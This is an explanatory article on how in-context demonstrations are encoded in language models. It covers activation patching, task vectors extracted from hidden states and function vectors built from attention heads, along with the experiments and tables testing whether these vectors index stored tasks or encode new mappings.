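# Task vectors and function vectors: what they show about what in-context demonstrations encode

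## Demonstrations, hidden states and the two explanations to be tested

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) illustrates it with the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a capable model continues with "Yellow". Each input-output pair, such as "Apple → Red", is a demonstration. "Corn" is the query, the new input for which the model must produce an output. A zero-shot prompt contains only "Corn →", and nothing in it indicates that the answer should be a colour.

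The answer "Yellow" does not show what the model took from the two demonstrations. It may have recognised the relation between a food and its colour, which it met many times in training, and answered from what it had stored about corn. Or it may have worked out a rule from the pairs and applied it to corn. This prompt cannot distinguish the two explanations because the demonstrations follow the same rule as the training data.

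*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, listed this ambiguity among its limitations. It described a spectrum from recognising a task seen in training to learning a skill entirely anew, and suggested that different tasks fall at different points. Translation must come from training, while unscrambling words or using invented ones looked more like learning on the spot. In 2023 two groups of researchers found that one vector inside the model can replace much of what the demonstrations contribute, and since then the question has also been what that vector holds.

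### From tokens to an answer

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns each token a vector of numbers and revises that vector layer by layer. The vector at one token position after a given layer is a hidden state. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, describe the revision that one layer makes at one position as a sum. In simplified notation, with $K$ attention heads in the layer, it is

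$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{old}} + (a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_K) + m$$

The first term is the hidden state from the layer below. Each $a_k$ is the output of one attention head, a component that copies information from earlier positions to the current one. The last term is the output of a small feed-forward network (an MLP), which works on the current position alone. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

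In the colour prompt, the final position is the last arrow, so anything the model uses from "Apple → Red" has to reach that arrow through attention heads. This information can arrive over several layers, because heads can read from the demonstrations again in every layer. Only experiments can show whether one hidden state at an intermediate layer holds everything the task requires.

Induction heads come up often in this literature. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. At the last arrow, it attends to "Red" and "Green", the tokens after the earlier arrows. Copying can make colour words in general more likely, but copying alone cannot produce "Yellow", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

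### Patching

Suppose a researcher trains a classifier to tell, from the hidden state at the last arrow, whether a prompt was about colours or capital cities. If the classifier succeeds, the hidden state correlates with the task. But the classifier might be relying on traces of the words "Apple" and "Lime" that no later layer uses. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) explains that such a probe detects what information is present but doesn't show what information the model uses.

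Patching addresses that gap. It means overwriting or adding to an internal activation during a run, to see what the activation causes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, such as "The Louvre is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a destination prompt, "The Colosseum is in", but replace one activation with the saved one.
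3. Check whether the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".

Nothing else in the destination run has changed, so any shift in the output comes from the patch. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment tests. If the source were an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the two prompts would name the same landmark in different languages, and the same patch would locate where the model represents the language of the prompt.

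Researchers often report the result as a fraction of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{destination}}}{P_{\text{source}} - P_{\text{destination}}}$$

Here $P$ is the probability of the source prompt's answer. The measure is 0 when the patch has no effect and 1 when it fully restores the source behaviour. It exceeds 1 when the patch makes that answer more probable than the source prompt does.

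A patch that restores a behaviour shows that the activation is sufficient for it in that setting. To test whether the activation is necessary, a researcher puts a corrupted activation into a working run and sees whether the behaviour breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can disagree. If two heads carry the same information, restoring either one is enough to recover the behaviour, but corrupting either one alone leaves it intact. Inserting a task vector into a zero-shot prompt is a test of sufficiency, so a model could respond to the vector there and still use other mechanisms when the prompt contains demonstrations.

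Heimersheim and Nanda also say that any patching result applies only to the kinds of prompt the experimenter tried. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, adds that a patch can create a hidden state unlike any the model normally produces and can change several correlated variables at once. It recommends combining patches with ablation (removing a component), new families of prompts, and control patches from unrelated states.

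### The stored-task and new-mapping readings

On the stored-task reading, the vector is an index to a procedure already in the weights, and the demonstrations help only by showing which procedure to select. The idea predates the vectors. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) argued that a model has to infer a hidden "concept" behind each training document to continue it coherently, and that it infers the concept shared by the examples in a prompt in the same way. The demonstrations are then evidence about which known concept applies.

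On the new-mapping reading, the vector holds parameters of a function that the model inferred from the demonstrations, much as a linear classifier, $h(x;\theta) = \theta \cdot x$, has coefficients $\theta$ that depend on its training set. Hendel and colleagues borrow this framework and write the model's output for demonstrations $S$ and query $x$ as $f(x; \mathcal{A}(S))$, where $\mathcal{A}$ turns the demonstrations into a vector $\theta$ and $f$ applies the vector to the query. The notation suggests the new-mapping reading but is compatible with both, since $\theta$ could be a set of freely adjustable coefficients or something closer to an entry number in a catalogue.

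Under both readings, a patched vector should induce a familiar task, so a successful patch does not decide between them. They differ on how much the correct pairings matter. If the stored-task reading is right, a vector from "Apple → Green, Lime → Red" should work nearly as well as one from the correct pairs, because the prompt still points to the colours of foods. If the new-mapping reading is right, swapping the outputs should damage the vector, because the model inferred the parameters from the pairs.

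An unfamiliar task is one whose mapping was absent or very rare in training. If the stored-task reading is right, the vector for such a task will fail or will induce the most similar task the model already has. If the new-mapping reading is right, the vector will make the model apply the new rule to queries that were not among the demonstrations.

In practice, it is hard to say which tasks are unfamiliar to a model. In the prompt "Apple → Seven, Lime → Two, Cherry → Seven, Pea → Two, Tomato →", red items map to seven and green items to two. No training document is likely to contain this code, yet a model can solve it by combining stored knowledge of colours with a small new mapping from colours to numbers. The stored-task explanation can't account for this if it requires the whole mapping to be stored already. It can if it lets the model combine known parts, but the more combining it allows,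 the harder it is to refute.

A model could also do an unfamiliar task well without any single vector carrying the task, because its attention heads can keep attending to the demonstrations. So evidence that models learn new mappings in context does not by itself show that task vectors hold those mappings.

### What models do with wrong labels

The behavioural evidence came first, and for a while it favoured stored tasks. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, normally with 16 demonstrations. When they replaced the correct labels with labels drawn at random from the same label set, performance fell by 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all models, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Other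 changes often lowered performance more. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly from the input.

Min and colleagues concluded that these models do not learn new tasks at test time, if learning means capturing the correspondence between inputs and labels. Random labels only partly remove that correspondence, because about half the pairs in a two-way task are still correct. When every label was wrong, one model, GPT-J, lost nearly 10 points in classification but still did better than with no demonstrations.

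In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) then split the effect into task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model uses the inputs and labels, but not how they are paired, to identify the mapping, and then relies on what it learned in training. In task learning, it picks up a new mapping from the pairs. They isolated recognition by using random labels. To isolate learning, they replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, assigned consistently within each prompt but redrawn for each new one, and removed any wording that gave the task away.

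Across 16 classification datasets and three model families, accuracy with random labels was better than chance even in the smallest models and stayed roughly flat with larger models or more demonstrations. Accuracy with arbitrary symbols started low but rose, and in the largest models with 32 demonstrations it was well above accuracy with random labels. So both abilities exist, and Min and colleagues had mostly measured recognition. But Pan and colleagues note that a large model might link the symbols back to concepts from training, which they say could count as an advanced form of recognition. The same difficulty applies to the fruit code above.

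Later work has weakened the claim that labels barely matter. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) measured the probability that models gave to the right label, which is a more sensitive measure than accuracy. Where models beat chance with correct labels, random labels almost always made their predictions worse, and the largest model (LLaMa-2-70B) did worse with random labels on all nine tasks. They also built a task that could not have been in the training data, in which models had to decide which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message. All but one of the models beat chance. This is good evidence that models can learn a new relationship in context, though a general sense of writing style presumably helped.

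Flipped labels, where "positive" consistently means negative, are a harder test, because the model has to act against its training. The evidence is mixed. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that large models can follow flipped labels, while small ones ignore them. Kossen and colleagues found that even the smaller models shifted their predictions, but that performance levelled off with the models still less certain than under normal labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that every model it compared could learn flipped versions of tasks that depend on understanding a given text. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), however, in-context learning without fine-tuning struggled severely with flipped labels.

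Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, built patterns from random tokens instead of using meaningful labels. The models could continue patterns they were unlikely to have memorised, but did so less well when the tokens were rare. An abstract rule should work equally well with any tokens, so the models seem to be using something between recall and a general algorithm.

### Two senses of "task recognition"

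The meaning of "task recognition" has changed since Pan and colleagues introduced the term. In their sense, a model recognises the task in the colour prompt when it identifies the task as "give the food's colour", and it can then answer "Yellow". *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term the same way. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) uses a nearly identical prompt, in which "Apple" has the label "Red" and "Banana" is the query, and tests for task recognition by checking whether "Red" triggers the token "color", which is not in the prompt.

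Yang and colleagues credit the distinction to Pan and colleagues but define recognition more narrowly, as identifying the set of possible answers. A model that has recognised the colour task has narrowed the output to colour words but does not yet favour "Yellow" over "Purple". Choosing the right word counts as task learning, even if the model learned the colour of corn in training. So a result about "task learning" under their definition does not necessarily concern new mappings.

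The set of possible answers also has a strong effect. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave small models (at most 8 billion parameters) descriptions of dogs and cats with nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex". The models put 42 to 67% of their probability on the nonsense words from the prompt and less than 0.2% on the correct animal. Random labels like those of Min and colleagues leave the answer set intact, which may be part of why they hurt performance so little. Liu takes the result as evidence against the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues. That seems too strong, since "answer with one of these words" is itself a reasonable inference from such a prompt. The models clearly adopted an answer set that did not come from any stored task.

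### Task vectors in weight space

"Task vector" also has an older meaning. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tune a model on a task and subtract the original weights from the new ones:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

Adding a multiple of $\tau$ to a model's weights improves its performance on the task, and subtracting one worsens it. When Ilharco and colleagues subtracted a vector for toxic writing from GPT-2 Large, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. A vector of this kind has one number for every weight. Obtaining it requires training, and applying it changes the model itself. Hendel and colleagues knowingly reused the name for something much smaller, a hidden state that the model computes while processing a prompt. They call this hidden state $\theta$, the letter Ilharco and colleagues use for weights.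 From here on, "task vector" means the hidden state.

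## Extracting a task vector from a hidden state and patching it in

Write $T([S,x])$ for a transformer's answer to a prompt with demonstrations $S$ and query $x$. Attention heads can read both $S$ and $x$ in every layer, so the answer could depend on the two together in any way at all. The model might find the demonstration most similar to the query and adapt its output, as a nearest-neighbour method does. In that case no part of the computation would represent the task by itself. Hendel and colleagues proposed that the answer instead comes from the two-stage formula introduced earlier:

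$$T([S,x]) = f(x; \mathcal{A}(S))$$

This equation rests on two assumptions, either of which could be false. $\mathcal{A}$ has to produce the vector $\theta$ without using the query, and $f$ has to apply it without using the demonstrations again. If both hold, then fixing the model's weights and varying $\theta$ gives a family of functions, $\mathcal{H} = \{f(\cdot\,;\theta)\}$, known in learning theory as a hypothesis class, and in-context learning amounts to picking one member of it. The simplest way for a transformer to do this is to build $\theta$ at the last arrow during the first $L$ layers and use it in the layers above.

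### The procedure

With the colour prompt, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Put a dummy query after the demonstrations, which gives "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", and run the model on this prompt.
2. Save the hidden state at the last arrow after layer $L$. This is the task vector $\theta$.
3. Run the model on the zero-shot prompt "Corn →". After layer $L$, overwrite the hidden state at the arrow with $\theta$.
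4. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and check whether the model outputs "Yellow".
5. Repeat this for different values of $L$ on a development set, and keep the layer that gives the highest accuracy.

Step 1 uses a dummy query because the arrow can attend to all the tokens before it, including the query, in the first $L$ layers. If the query were "Corn", the saved state might already contain "Yellow", and the patch would only copy that answer from one run to another. With "Plum", a leaked answer would be "Purple", which is wrong for corn. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking the arrow's attention to the query, but this performed poorly.

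Using many prompts also weakens the influence of any one query. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) collects hidden states from 100 prompts per task, each with 60 demonstrations. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) first averages the last hidden state over a set of prompts and adds the average to a zero-shot run, then builds a stronger vector from attention heads.

Step 3 removes the demonstrations so that later layers cannot get the task from them directly. If "Apple → Red" were still in the prompt, attention heads above layer $L$ could read it again, and a correct answer would not show that $\theta$ was enough. In "Corn →", they can read only the query. The patch erases anything the arrow position had gathered about corn and may leave traces of plum in its place, so to output "Yellow", the model has to combine the task from $\theta$ with the food from the neighbouring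 position.

### How much of the accuracy survives

Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks in four groups: letter and list operations, translation, grammar, and factual knowledge. Every answer was a single token. They used seven models from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 10 to 20% without demonstrations, but with the task vector patched in, the models reached around 80 to 90% of their normal in-context accuracy.

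These averages hide large differences between tasks. Some of the results for Pythia 12B were:

| Task | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with patch | In context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 0.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Verb to its "-ing" form | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Singular to plural | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| English to Spanish | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| First item of a list | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
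| Next letter | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Previous letter | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

The two letter tasks are the most informative rows. They are mirror images, so a rule inferred from the demonstrations should be about equally simple for both. Yet Pythia 12B scored higher on next letter with the patch than with the demonstrations in context, while on previous letter its in-context score was low and its patched score was little more than half of that. GPT-J and all three LLaMA models also did better on next letter with the patch than in context, and no model got above 0.56 on previous letter with the patch.

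The stored-task reading predicts this asymmetry. Text runs through the alphabet forwards far more often than backwards, so the model has a well-practised forward procedure that the vector only has to trigger. But the evidence is only suggestive, because Pythia 12B struggles with previous letter even with the demonstrations in its context, so part of the difficulty is in carrying out the task rather than representing it. The new-mapping reading can also explain the result if $\theta$ encodes something like a direction through the alphabet and the later layers are better at stepping forwards. Each letter task also has only about 25 distinct queries, so the pattern across models should count for more than any one cell.

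Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, with 0 to 32 demonstrations. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors from prompts with more demonstrations worked better, and patched accuracy rose roughly in proportion to in-context accuracy. So the vector captures much of the benefit of extra demonstrations. This again fits both readings, since more examples would help a model either identify a stored task or estimate the parameters of a new one.

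The two exceptions were counting tasks, in which the model had to say how many words in a list of three were colours or fruits. In-context accuracy improved substantially with more demonstrations, but even with 32 the vector recovered less than half of that accuracy. These tasks were also hard to transfer in Qwen3 models. Li and colleagues suggest that counting may need a running state that the models do not condense into one position, or that the patch cannot restart the counting process.

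### Clusters, words and conflicting tasks

If $\theta$ represents the task, it should change little when the demonstrations or the dummy query change. Hendel and colleagues used LLaMA 7B to compute 50 vectors for each task, each from different demonstrations and a different dummy query. In a two-dimensional projection, the vectors formed a separate cluster for each task, with related tasks close together. Projections of this kind can exaggerate clusters, but the distances between the vectors themselves were also usually smaller within a task than between tasks.

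This clustering is good evidence that the vectors are stable, but it doesn't show what they encode. Vectors for the same task would cluster whether they were estimates of the same function or look-ups of the same catalogue entry. They would also cluster by task if they recorded only the kind of answer required, as long as that differed between tasks.

They also tried to interpret $\theta$ by multiplying it by the model's output matrix, as if it had come from the last layer, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. In LLaMA 13B, the top-scoring tokens for the previous-letter task included "alphabet" and "preceding", and those for French-to-English translation included "English" and "translate". None of these words was in the prompt. They seem to describe the task, as one would hope if $\theta$ selects a procedure stored in the model.

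Results from the other models make this less impressive. For country capitals, the top tokens in GPT-J were mostly cities, such as London, Paris and Berlin, which suggests a set of likely answers more than a name for the task. In Pythia 12B, the top tokens for French-to-English translation were items such as "in", "and" and "m". The patched model still scored 0.68 on that task, compared with 0.80 for in-context learning, so a vector can work without a readable description of the task. Readable words in a vector may be a by-product of how the model stores the task, and the projection can't show whether later layers use them.

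A zero-shot patch leaves open whether the model would still rely on the vector with demonstrations in view. In the conflicting-task test, Hendel and colleagues therefore left the demonstrations for one task in the prompt and patched in the vector for another task with the same kind of input:

| Task in the demonstrations | Accuracy without patch | Task of the patched vector | Accuracy on the patched task |
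|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 0.96 | Present to "-ing" form | 0.95 |
| Last item of a list | 0.95 | First item of a list | 0.78 |
| Next letter | 0.92 | Lowercase to uppercase | 0.77 |

With demonstrations such as "go → went" in the prompt, the patched model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. Hendel and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on $\theta$ and largely disregards the demonstrations. This result is stronger than the zero-shot one because the vector overrides conflicting demonstrations that remain in the prompt. It does not establish how much the later layers use the demonstrations when the vector and the prompt agree.

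A later experiment suggests that patching loses information even when the receiving prompt has its own demonstrations. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) took the hidden state from a prompt with eight demonstrations and patched it into another prompt with eight demonstrations of the same task but a different query. If the hidden state held only the task, the patch should not have changed accuracy. Instead, Llama-3.1-8B's mean accuracy over seven datasets fell from just under 80% to 56%. Part of the loss may come from using the same middle layer for every dataset. Another part may come from overwriting information about the query, some of which is normally present in the arrow's hidden state by that layer.

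### Ways the procedure goes wrong

The most common problem is choosing the wrong layer. *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (2024) tracked the hidden state at the last position in models that take both images and text. The state reflected the input token at that position for roughly the first half of the layers, the task for the next 40%, and the answer for the last 10%. If text-only models behave similarly, a vector taken from too early a layer should contain no information about the demonstrations, and the model will respond to "Corn →" much as it does without a patch. A vector from too late a layer should already contain the answer to the dummy query, so the model will output "Purple".

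The best layer also differs between models. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2026) ran the procedure on 3,096 tasks and found that accuracy peaked around layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3-8B but layer 24 of 36 in Qwen-3-8B. When Yang and colleagues fixed the layer at 16 in Llama-3.1-8B, extracted vectors scored only 37.8% on average in zero-shot prompts. A poor score at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a model has no task vector. But trying every layer and reporting the best score on the same queries overstates accuracy, because the best score is partly luck. Li and colleagues avoided this by choosing the layer for each task on 50 queries and testing on the rest.

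Leakage from the query is harder to spot because it raises accuracy. It shows up when a vector works for the query it came from but fails for others. Using a dummy query keeps the leak from raising accuracy, but information about the dummy still leaks into the vector and may cause some of the errors that remain after patching.

Answers of several tokens raise a different difficulty, because the patch is applied only once, at the arrow, and the model generates each later token from a new, unpatched position. Tikhonov and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B to turn descriptions of cars into JSON with the fields "color", "city" and "model". The average probability of the word "color" where the first field name belonged was 0.00, both without a patch and with a vector patched in at the arrow. It rose to 0.81 when they instead patched in a hidden state from the matching position inside a demonstration's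 answer.

Length alone doesn't make patching fail, though. In the same study, a single vector made the model translate a whole sentence into French, or turn "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water." The patched model tended to fail on tasks with several steps. Asked to sort "Banana, Pen, Shark" by type, it listed the three words in different orders. Tikhonov and colleagues used another language model to grade the answers, and it consistently gave higher marks for format than for correctness. This suggests that the vector often conveyed what sort of answer to give but not how to work it out. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) predicted and found another kind of failure, on mappings that run in both directions.

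Finally, a high score after patching is weak evidence for a task vector if the model can already do the task without demonstrations. LLaMA 30B picked the first item of a list 96% of the time with no demonstrations and no patch, and patching in the vector raised this to 98%. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) therefore counts a task vector as successfully formed only if patched performance is close to in-context performance and better than zero-shot. The first-item task in LLaMA 30B barely meets the second condition, and the previous-letter task in Pythia 12B clearly fails the first.

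### What a successful patch establishes

Strictly, accuracy doesn't test the equation. Two runs can have the same accuracy and get different queries wrong, whereas the equation requires the same output for every query. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose a more demanding comparison:

$$d_{\text{NTP}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[ D_{\text{KL}}\big( P_{\text{icl}}(\cdot \mid x, S) \,\|\, P_{\text{tv}}(\cdot \mid x, \theta) \big) \right]$$

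Here $P_{\text{icl}}$ is the model's distribution over the possible labels given the demonstrations, and $P_{\text{tv}}$ is its distribution given only the vector. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ more. In tests of four extraction methods on two models, vectors with a lower divergence tended to give higher accuracy, with most correlations above 0.6 in absolute value. Accuracy is thus a reasonable but imprecise proxy for agreement with in-context learning.

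When the patch works, it shows that the vector is sufficient to induce the task given this model's weights. The weights matter because the demonstrations "Apple → Red, Lime → Green" don't include the colour of corn, so "Yellow" has to come from the layers that make up $f$. The same is true of capitals and translations. In such tasks, $\theta$ cannot contain the whole mapping. The open question is whether it selects a ready-made "colour of food" procedure or sets adjustable parameters that determine what the later layers retrieve.

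The equation is compatible with both possibilities. Hendel and colleagues arrived at it from learning theory, but Kwon and colleagues arrive at the same two stages from the Bayesian account of in-context learning:

$$P(y \mid x, S) = \int P(y \mid x, \theta)\, P(\theta \mid S)\, d\theta$$

If the demonstrations leave little doubt about the task, the integral reduces to a single value of $\theta$, and the model answers using that value and the query.

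Yang and colleagues trained a vector by gradient descent, rather than extracting one, to maximise the probability of the correct answers in zero-shot prompts. At the layer where extracted vectors reached 37.8%, trained ones reached 83.5%, slightly more than the model reached with in-context demonstrations. The trained vectors did not come from demonstrations, so their success shows only that the layers above the patch in a frozen model can do a task when given a suitable vector. Hendel and colleagues' distinctive contribution is to show that a model produces such a vector itself when it reads demonstrations.

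Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026), in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, found something similar by adjusting extracted vectors. They split each vector into a part that favours all the candidate labels equally, a part that favours the correct label over the others, and a remainder. Changing the size of the first two parts often raised accuracy, and adjusting the vector along random directions sometimes did too. Many different vectors can evidently induce the same task, so it is risky to infer a vector's contents from the fact that it works. The split does show that one vector can affect both the range of answers and the choice among them, though, as noted earlier, choosing the right label isn't by itself evidence of a new mapping.

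A single vector has enough room to specify a new function, so its size doesn't show that it must be an index to a stored one. A rough count illustrates this. Choosing one of 1,000 stored tasks takes $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits. Specifying an arbitrary code that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another means choosing one of $26!$ permutations, which takes $\log_2 26! \approx 88$ bits. The hidden states in the models that Hendel and colleagues used have between 2,560 and 6,656 dimensions. At 16 bits per number, even the smallest has room for 40,960 bits.

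A model can use only part of that room, but that part is more than enough for the letter code. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, 2025) trained single input vectors to make frozen models reproduce a given text, and measured how many bits of uncertainty about the text each vector removed. The figure ranged from about 400 bits in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to about 4,900 in Llama-3.1-8B. Even the lowest figure is more than four times what the letter code needs.

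These figures apply to vectors found by an optimiser, not to hidden states a model formed while reading a prompt. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious caveat in *Progressive Cramming*. They fitted an average of 1,438 tokens into one vector for Llama-3.1-8B, even while requiring perfect reproduction. But placing such a vector before the original text lowered the models' scores on multiple-choice questions, even though the models could still read the text, and almost destroyed their ability to generate answers. They conclude that the vectors may work by brittle steering and may not encode the text in a form the model can use flexibly. So even if a hidden state has room for a letter code, the model may not be able to write one there or look letters up in it.

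The demonstrations can impose a tighter limit than the vector. Five pairs from an unknown letter code supply only $\log_2(26 \times 25 \times 24 \times 23 \times 22) \approx 23$ of the 88 bits needed to specify the code. A model that has seen only those five pairs has to guess the other 21 letters, however large the vector is.

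## Building a function vector from attention heads

The hidden state at the last arrow contains everything the model has gathered at that position, including traces of the dummy query and the arrow. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues used a smaller part of it, the outputs of a few attention heads. They focused on heads because these are the components that bring information from the demonstrations to the last position. The function vector for a task is the sum of the chosen heads' average outputs on that task.

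### From head outputs to a vector

The procedure starts with 100 ordinary prompts for each task $t$, each with ten demonstrations. Let $a_{\ell j}(p)$ be the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ at the last token of prompt $p$. Todd and colleagues average this output over the task's prompts, $P_t$:

$$\bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

The prompts have different demonstrations and queries, so the average mostly keeps what they have in common.

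The next step is to find out which heads matter. Todd and colleagues run the model on prompts with shuffled labels, such as "arrive → small, big → rare, common → depart", where the outputs no longer match their inputs. During the run, they replace one head's output with its average from the ordinary prompts. The head's causal indirect effect (CIE) is the change this makes to the probability of the correct answer $y$:

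$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $f(\tilde{p})[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$ after the shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$. Averaging over 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks, with $\tilde{p}_{t,i}$ as the $i$-th prompt for task $t$, gives the head's average indirect effect (AIE):

$$\text{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{18 \times 25} \sum_{t=1}^{18} \sum_{i=1}^{25} \text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}_{t,i})$$

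The heads with the highest AIE form a set $\mathcal{A}$ (not to be confused with the $\mathcal{A}$ that turns demonstrations into $\theta$). The function vector is the sum of their average outputs on the task:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t}$$

Todd and colleagues use the vector by adding it to the hidden state at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the model (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J).

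They used 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. They chose 10 for GPT-J because accuracy on most tasks levelled off at about that number. The same heads are used for every task, and only their average outputs differ. A head that mattered a lot for one task but little for the other 17 could therefore be left out.

The shuffled prompts still contain the usual format and the full set of outputs. A head scores high if its normal output adds something these don't provide, which need not be the correct pairing of inputs and outputs. Of the queries that GPT-J answers correctly with ordinary demonstrations, it answers 39.1% correctly with shuffled ones, compared with 5.5% with none. The model can often recognise the task, in Pan and colleagues' sense, without correct pairs, so a head might score well just by making that recognition more certain.

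### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose hidden states have only two dimensions, and a single head, H, outputs (2, 0), (4, 1) and (3, 2) on three ordinary antonym prompts. Its average output for antonyms is then (3, 1).

On a shuffled prompt with the query "hot", H outputs (0, 2), and the model gives "cold" a probability of 0.10. Replacing (0, 2) with (3, 1) raises the probability to 0.18, so the CIE is 0.08. On a second shuffled prompt, with the query "early", the same replacement raises the probability of "late" from 0.30 to 0.34, a CIE of 0.04. The average CIE for antonyms is therefore 0.06. For country capitals, H has a different average output, (−1, 2), and the average CIE is 0.02. H's AIE, the average over the two tasks, is 0.04.

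Now suppose that H and another head, G, have the highest AIE in the model, and that G's average output for antonyms is (1, −2). The function vector for antonyms is then

$$v_{\text{antonym}} = (3, 1) + (1, -2) = (4, -1)$$

The vector for capitals uses the same two heads but starts from H's other average, (−1, 2).

An AIE of 0.04 would be high in a real model. The largest for any head is about 0.053 in GPT-J and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B. No single head restores much of the task, which is why the method adds up the outputs of several heads.

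### Differences from patching a whole state

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, write both methods as one formula:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow \alpha h_\ell + \lambda v_t$$

With $\lambda = 1$, setting $\alpha$ to 0 overwrites the hidden state, as Hendel and colleagues do, and setting it to 1 adds the vector to what is already there. The two methods also differ in where the vector comes from:

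| | Task vector | Function vector |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Whole hidden state after one layer | Selected heads from several layers |
| Prompts | One, with a dummy query | Average of 100 |
| Insertion | Overwrites | Adds |

Adding the function vector to the hidden state at the last position preserves the information about the query already there, which overwriting would erase. But it also preserves any information that points to a different task, and the vector has to outweigh this. Averaging over prompts weakens the influence of any one query but keeps every feature the prompts share, including their format.

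Todd and colleagues also tried the intermediate option of averaging the whole hidden state and adding it. In GPT-J, this raised zero-shot accuracy from 5.5% to only 9.5%, while function vectors raised it to 57.5%. The gap is a good reason to choose heads when adding a vector, but it is weak evidence about Hendel and colleagues' method, which overwrites the state and searches for the best layer. The layer also matters when adding the average state, which gave 24.3% for antonyms at layer 12.

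The function vector combines heads from several layers, so adding it at a single layer can introduce a head's output too early. One of the ten heads in GPT-J is in layer 24, and adding the vector at layer 9 introduces that head's output 15 layers early. Todd and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because every layer adds its output to the same running sum. They also tested adding each head's average output at its own layer. In zero-shot prompts, this did about as well on most tasks, worse on English to French and better on the past tense, so the results don't seem to depend much on adding the outputs early.

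### Accuracy on new prompts and in ordinary text

The main results are averages over six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, country capitals, English to French, past tense and plurals.

| Model | Zero-shot | With vector | Shuffled labels | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

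These percentages count only queries that the model already answered correctly with ten demonstrations. The 57.5% is the share of those correct answers that the vector recovers in GPT-J, so it can't be compared directly with accuracy over all queries. Todd and colleagues repeated the GPT-J test without this filter, and accuracy fell only slightly on a few tasks, so the filter does not explain the effect.

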